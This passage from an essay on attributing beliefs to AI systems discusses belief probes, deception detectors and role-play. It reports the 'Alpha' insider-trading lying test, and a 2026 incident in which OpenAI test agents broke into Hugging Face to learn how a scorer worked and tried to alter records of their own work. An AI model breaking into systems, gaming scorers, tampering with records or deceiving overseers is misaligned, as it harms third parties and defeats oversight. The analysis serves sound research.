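In the first row, attributing a false belief works well because it gives a simple reason for a strange plan. Anything it predicts can also be predicted from the channels, but someone who knew only that the network took the wall for a gap could make the prediction without knowing about channels. Across 512 levels, the same change kept the neighbouring part of a plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that look far ahead, and in 48.9% for those that cover the next few moves. The obvious next test is whether the agent would push a box against a wall that it took to be open.

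In the second and third rows, describing the channels explains more than attributing beliefs. Because they knew that the signal fades, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied some of the weights by 1.2, and the network then solved the large level. Thinking about the network's beliefs could not have led to that remedy. The third row also shows that the network doesn't favour short solutions as such, although its training penalised every step. It picks whichever plan is finished first, which is usually the shorter one.

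In the last row, attributing beliefs and desires explains more for now, because Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet say how the network decides to switch between boxes. This advantage may disappear once they can. A more lasting advantage is that "it believes this route is open" also applies to a person at the same puzzle, or to a network of a different design. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, and the account of the channels can't apply to that network in detail.

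Another difficulty is that a belief that a route is open should be separate from the wish to use it, but Taufeeque and colleagues note that the numbers in the route channels also behave like values. A low number on a square may mean that a wall is in the way or that the agent has chosen another route. When Bush and colleagues added "never" to the short route, the agent may have taken the route to be blocked or may simply have had no plan to use it. Its behaviour would be the same in both cases. The rat's stored value for turning left was similarly ambiguous. The Othello network's tiles are clearer, because "this disc is mine" is true or false of the game whatever move comes next.

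### List's argument for agency

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) applies the idea behind the indispensability test to AI systems in general. He thinks a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and has control over its actions. To decide whether something is an intentional agent, he asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat it as one. For List, the indispensability of an intentional explanation is evidence of agency but doesn't constitute it, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. This is the evidential reading of the test, applied to agency instead of belief.

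List would attribute free will to a system only if viewing it as a choosing agent is "explanatorily clearly superior" to not doing so. He thinks a thermostat and a chess computer both fail this condition, the computer because we can describe it as a rule that turns each position into the next. But a table of every chess position would be far too long for anyone to write down. The rule becomes short only if we say that the computer makes the move with the highest score, and List concedes in a footnote that this may reintroduce the choosing agent.

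He is less convincing when he suggests that we may attribute free will to an AI system if it is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible. In 2019 nobody had a detailed explanation of how the Sokoban network worked, but by 2025 there was a good one. On this criterion, the case for its agency weakened as researchers found its plans, although finding them should have strengthened it. Complexity alone also proves little, because nobody can predict next month's weather from its particles, and we don't conclude that the weather has intentions.

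List's condition for control is more useful here. He says a mental state controls an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. Researchers can test both parts of this condition on a network. Changing the route channels changes the network's plan and usually its move, so these channels are good candidates for what List calls control variables. They also fit both sides of a contrast he draws, because they are parts of the low-level algorithm and they represent where the boxes will go.

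The condition alone can't exclude simple devices. If a thermostat's strip were straight, the furnace would stay off, and if the strip were bent on another cold day, the furnace would light. List therefore still needs the comparison with rival explanations to exclude the thermostat. For the Sokoban network, the best rival explanation is an account of its plans.

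## Language models and what their internals show about belief

The Sokoban network can't report which route it takes to be open, so researchers have to infer this from its activations and moves. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, will answer if someone asks what it believes. Its answers are weak evidence of belief, because its training would lead it to produce sentences beginning "I think" whether or not it had beliefs. It learned by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous amount of human writing, in which people often describe their beliefs. Its developers then trained it further on people's ratings of its replies.

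Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, gives the example of a Claude model that its developer, Anthropic, put in charge of a vending machine in its offices. The model claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods to customers. It could do neither, so these claims did not help predict what it would do next.

A board game also makes it easier to check what a model's internal state represents. In Othello, the colour a model stores for a tile is right or wrong by the rules, which also determine how changing that colour should change the legal moves. Conversations have no comparable rules. Our evidence is a language model's words, its activations and sometimes its actions, and these can suggest different beliefs.

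### The trading bot and the tip

One widely used test puts a model in the role of a trading bot called Alpha. A message gives it a tip that company policy forbids it to trade on. If it trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie. If it says no, its answer implies that it had no tip, even though it acted on one.

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe could separate a model's honest replies from its deceptive ones in several tests, including a version of this one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. We might conclude from this that the model believes it had a tip and is hiding it.

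Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that the model may instead be taking the whole scene as fiction and writing Alpha's part. The table compares the two possibilities.

| Evidence | If it takes the boss to be real | If it takes the scene to be fiction |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the trade | it wants the profit and trusts the tip | Alpha would make the trade |
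| It denies having a tip | it wants the boss not to know | Alpha would lie |
| The probe signals deception | it is deceiving someone | it is writing a lie for a character |
| Someone tells it to stop role-playing | it has a reason to keep up the denial | it drops the character |

The first three rows fit both accounts, which make different predictions only for the last row. Even that row is an imperfect test, because a model that took the boss to be real might confess when challenged. The probe doesn't settle which account is right, because it might give similar readings for a lie in a story and a lie to a person.

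### Four conditions for a belief inside the model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose criteria for when a language model's internal state counts as a belief. We can infer a person's beliefs from their bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would care about winning it. But researchers can read all its activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for a state that represents sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to produce its replies. They set four conditions for such a state, all matters of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

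Accuracy means that the state should mostly be right on subjects where we expect the model to know the answer. We require this because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does so well. But a probe can meet this condition for the wrong reason. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier tested a method that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published in 2023. Its probes classified over 80% of a set of common facts correctly, but only between 40% and 60% when the set also included negated sentences. We would expect this from a probe that detects whether words belong together, because it would mark both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true and be right about half the time.

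Coherence means that the state should be logically consistent and shouldn't change when a claim is reworded. If a model strongly believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should believe just as strongly that the dog is to the left of the cup. We can check this condition without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer can't be confident both that it's even and that it's odd.

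Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to train a probe without telling it which sentences were true. If the probe gives a sentence the probability p and its negation the probability q, its penalty is

penalty = (p − (1 − q))² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term of the probe's training penalty penalizes inconsistency, and the second penalizes probabilities near 0.5. Take the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. A probe for truth gives the myth 0 and its negation 1, while a probe for what most people believe might give the myth 1 and its negation 0. Both have a penalty of 0, as would a probe that labeled every truth false and every falsehood true. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that coherence can't identify belief because too many other things are also coherent.

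Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state should work on different subjects. If a probe works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities, we can't rely on it for a subject where we don't already know the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite somewhat unfavourable evidence from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found in 2023 that the direction in a model's activations separating true from false sentences could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities.

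Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it ensures that the representation is useful to us. That is an odd condition to put on belief itself. They allow that if a model tracked the truth in a dozen different ways, all of which affected what it did, it would have beliefs in some sense. So a model that fails this condition may still have beliefs, but we can't read them with one probe.

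Use means that the model should rely on the state as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and wants to stay dry. It can recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should recommend the newspaper. Researchers could also change the desire, as success semantics suggests. If the person wants to get soaked, the altered model should treat the umbrella as an acceptable choice.

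Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, changed the activations that seemed to encode truth, and looked at how its answers changed. The experiment shows that these activations affect the model's verdicts. It is harder to establish whether they also affect what the model recommends or does when nobody has asked about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein note that any such effect would depend on the model's goals, since a model that aims to inform people and one that aims to mislead them both benefit from true beliefs but use them differently.

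A 2025 study by Stewart Slocum and colleagues comes closer to testing several conditions together. They trained models on invented documents presenting a false claim as fact, then tested whether the claim affected reasoning several steps removed from it and whether the model kept to it when challenged. They also used probes to check whether the model represented the claim like its ordinary knowledge. The method often worked. But claims that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile, and probes could distinguish them from things the model had learned normally, which is some evidence that the conditions go together.

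Probing studies have therefore met the accuracy condition for plain facts but only partly met the others. The high scores of the 2025 deception probes don't change this much, because they depend on someone correctly labelling which replies were deceptive. Even if every probe failed, that wouldn't prove that a model has no beliefs. Smith and colleagues mention chess programs that often play discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line for another. An opponent can predict these attacks, even though the program may have no internal state for "discovered attack" and may find each one by searching through moves.

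### Beliefs that depend on the prompt

A deception detector is a method for telling when an AI system is trying to achieve something by creating a false belief in someone else. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded that researchers lack the clearly labelled examples needed to test one, largely because it is hard to say what a model believes.

We can treat belief, desire and action as a triangle in which knowing two corners lets us work out the third. An animal probably wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so we can usually guess its desire and then infer what it believes from what it does. We know much less about what a language model wants, if anything. In a plain conversation its only actions are utterances, so we can't check what it says against what else it does. The thermostat raised the same difficulty, because we couldn't tell from its behavior whether it had a false belief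 or an unusual desire.

Smith and colleagues describe a user who asks a multiple-choice question about a virus, says that the right answer would help him make a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. If a model that would otherwise have answered correctly picks a wrong letter, we could say it is deceiving him. But Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting his plan. Smith and colleagues think it wanted both to refuse and to follow the format instruction, but they admit that it may have wanted to deceive him and been unable to keep quiet.

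A model's beliefs also seem to change with its instructions. In a scenario from MASK, a set of tests for lying, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who knew about a breach in a secure facility. When the President asked about the breach, Gemini answered that the facility was "100% secure" and described itself snapping to attention. Larger and newer models generally said that they wouldn't expect to see such instructions in real use. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess who had written the instructions, it often named an AI safety researcher. When they told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always answered as Gemini again.

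Smith and colleagues got a different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. It was very hard to make Gemini give up this claim without strong evidence or something close to a trick. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers think the first instruction changed what the model believed about its identity. If so, it would be wrong to label "I am Qwen" a lie.

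They infer that model beliefs are much less stable than those of animals or people. On their view, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it predicts behaviour. Attributing a belief that disappears when someone rewords the question predicts very little, so this instability weakens the case for attributing beliefs to models.

This seems right about a model's beliefs about its situation, but less clearly right about its other beliefs. Gemini would still say that Paris is in France even if it thought it was Qwen. Its view of its situation is unstable partly because it has so little evidence to go on. A person who was told that she was someone else could look in a mirror, whereas Gemini has mainly its instructions. Changing its mind when its instructions change doesn't obviously show that it lacks beliefs, though it makes those beliefs less useful for predicting what it will do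 in other contexts.

The consequences for a detector are more serious. Suppose a test contains 100 replies labelled deceptive, but 90 are role-play and only 10 are real attempts to mislead someone. A detector that recognises only role-play would catch 90 of the 100 and seem excellent, but it would miss all 10 of the replies it was built to find. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet check whether detectors trained on simple lies will fail on serious ones. They suggest studying models that take actions, because a model's actions can contradict its statements.

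### From caution to undemanding beliefs

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan urged caution about attributing beliefs to language models. In 2022 he wrote that "a bare-bones LLM doesn't 'really' know anything" because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained for with how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, though believing truths helped them do so. A model might likewise keep track of what is true because doing so helps it predict text.

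Shanahan's claim was about the "bare-bones" model, meaning the model on its own. He thought the case was less clear for a model within a larger system that can check its claims against the world. Many systems can now do this, since they run programs, read the results and adjust what they do next. In 2023 he and his colleagues suggested that we think of chatbots as playing roles, so that we can use words like "believes" to predict their behavior without supposing that anyone is behind the character. Shevlin notes that they were careful not to make strong claims about what mental states the models really have.

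Shevlin objects that role-play normally needs a player. We can predict how an angry character in a play will behave because an actor with real intentions is making him seem angry. If nothing behind the chatbot has beliefs or goals, we need another explanation of why treating it as though it had them works so well. One could answer that the chatbot puts together fragments of what people have written. This explains a model that drifts between voices, but Shevlin finds it less convincing for one that keeps a consistent purpose while searching the web, taking in new information and working with other agents.

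Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that because people naturally attribute beliefs to language models, we have reason to do the same unless something defeats that reason. They limit the claim to states that don't demand much of a system, such as knowledge, belief and desire, and ask for more caution about conscious experience. On this approach a sceptic has to produce a defeater, whereas Morgan's canon is usually thought to put the burden of proof on whoever attributes the mental state.

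One possible objection to attributing beliefs to language models is that they fail at easy tasks, such as counting the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the model receives the word in a few chunks, not letter by letter, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Another objection is that a model merely predicts words, which resembles the argument that a network's weights make its beliefs redundant. They answer that this defeats the attribution only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. "It predicts the next word" fits every reply a model could give, so it doesn't tell us which reply to expect. But if we say that a model understands other people's false beliefs, we can expect it to pass other tests of that understanding.

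But people also attribute more demanding states than belief to chatbots. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom had at some time believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious. If everyday practice alone justified attributing beliefs, it would justify attributing sentience or consciousness too. Grzankowski and colleagues can reply that training on people's descriptions of their experiences is enough to explain why a model describes experiences, whereas a model trained on examples of reasoning may have learned to reason. That distinction is fair, but it makes the case for belief depend on what a model can do, and the fact that people talk about its beliefs adds little.

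Interpretationists, whose view is close to the constitutive reading of the indispensability test, can accept the attribution more readily. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have argued along these lines that language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and the ability to act, have beliefs and desires. Many of these agents keep written notes of their observations and plans, and consult them before acting. Such a note meets the condition of use more clearly than a pattern found by a probe, because we can change the note and watch what the agent does. But we can misread a note about as easily as any other text, since the model might treat it as part of a story.

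Shevlin proposes describing how belief-like a system's states are in several respects, instead of asking whether it has beliefs. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Andy Egan's work on delusions. A patient with Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has replaced a family member, but doesn't fit this into the rest of what he thinks, for instance by explaining who did it or why. Egan suggests that such a state lies partway between believing and imagining. It might be very belief-like in how firmly the patient holds it, but much less so in how it responds to evidence or combines with his other beliefs.

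A language model's states would be like human beliefs in some ways but not others. Unlike a chess computer's states, they cover almost any subject people write about and combine to produce new conclusions. But what a model picks up during a conversation usually disappears when the conversation ends, and giving up a belief doesn't upset it. Shevlin thinks this lets us attribute beliefs to models without pretending that those beliefs are just like ours.

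The proposal describes the role-playing cases well, because the secret service agent's knowledge of the breach looks roughly like a state between belief and imagination. It helps less in deciding where attribution should stop. A thermostat's strip also has a profile, with low scores in nearly every respect, and Shevlin excludes chess computers by conjecturing that whatever they share with people is too general to explain much. That conjecture brings back the indispensability test, applied to each respect in which a state might resemble belief.

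### What OpenAI's agents were trying to find out

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare claims that AI systems scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers don't share, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They think the ape researchers relied too heavily on anecdotes, attributed human traits too freely and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had a chimpanzee called Nim taught to sign, reviewed the videotapes and found that Nim was often copying what his teachers had just signed. A model that lies in a scenario written to make it lie may likewise be following cues.

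In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the break-in in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their report is a good test of what belief attribution adds, because they had detailed records and still explained the events by what the agents were trying to learn.

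The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tests, as we might guess. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by the intended route, but had found another way to work out the answers. They believed, from reading a paper about the test, that the scorer would check the record of their work and fail anyone who had got the answer improperly. This belief was false. OpenAI was not running any such check, so an agent could have got full marks by handing in its answer.

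The log of the agents' actions shows that they didn't submit answers they could have submitted, and put a great deal of effort into something else. Their wanting a high score makes this more puzzling. Their false belief about the scorer explains it, and also explains why they warned newcomers not to look at the answers, which they thought would count against them, and why they tried to alter the records of their own work. It also explains their choice of target, since many agents already thought their tasks were impossible and hoped that records of other tests would show how the scorer decided. One mistaken belief explains all these actions, just as the ant's mistaken distance explained both where it walked and where it searched.

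The belief unifies these actions better than it predicts new ones. If the investigators are right, agents who knew that nobody would check their records should have submitted their answers and stopped. The investigators could not test this on the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. The rival explanations were also weak. Nobody had a mechanistic description of this model like the one for Sokoban, so the alternatives to the belief were a list of the actions and vague explanations such as a trained habit of looking for loopholes. Such a habit could explain why the agents kept trying to cheat, but not why they avoided answers they already had.

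The agents showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, which fits the belief badly, because a scorer that read everything would have seen the reasoning too. The investigators don't know why. The agents may have believed that the scorer wouldn't look at their reasoning, or training may have left them with a habit of not worrying about it. The overtrained rats raised the same question of belief or habit, but in their case an experimenter could answer it by changing the value of the food.

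The evidence for the belief came partly from the agents' written reasoning, which the records included. Smith and colleagues accept this kind of evidence for 2025 models but warn that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces the behaviour. Here the agents' actions support what they wrote. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which they would have had little reason to do if they had thought a correct answer was enough. Even an agent that thought the exercise was a game would have needed some belief about the scorer to act this way.

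METR describes its findings as preliminary and qualifies this one with "seemed". The investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long for anyone to read in full, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents involved in the incident, and the investigators say they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The investigators are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can check by hand.

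The number of agents that held the belief is also uncertain. A search of the transcripts found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their records. Earlier searches gave about 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted other ways of tampering with the scorer. "The agents believed" is therefore a generalisation, like a model of the average chimpanzee. Summerfield and colleagues' warning about anecdotes also applies, because AI agents inclined to sympathise with their subjects chose many of the examples that the investigators read. Researchers could test the explanation on another model by credibly telling half the agents that the scorer checks only the answer, then counting how many in each half hand in the answer.
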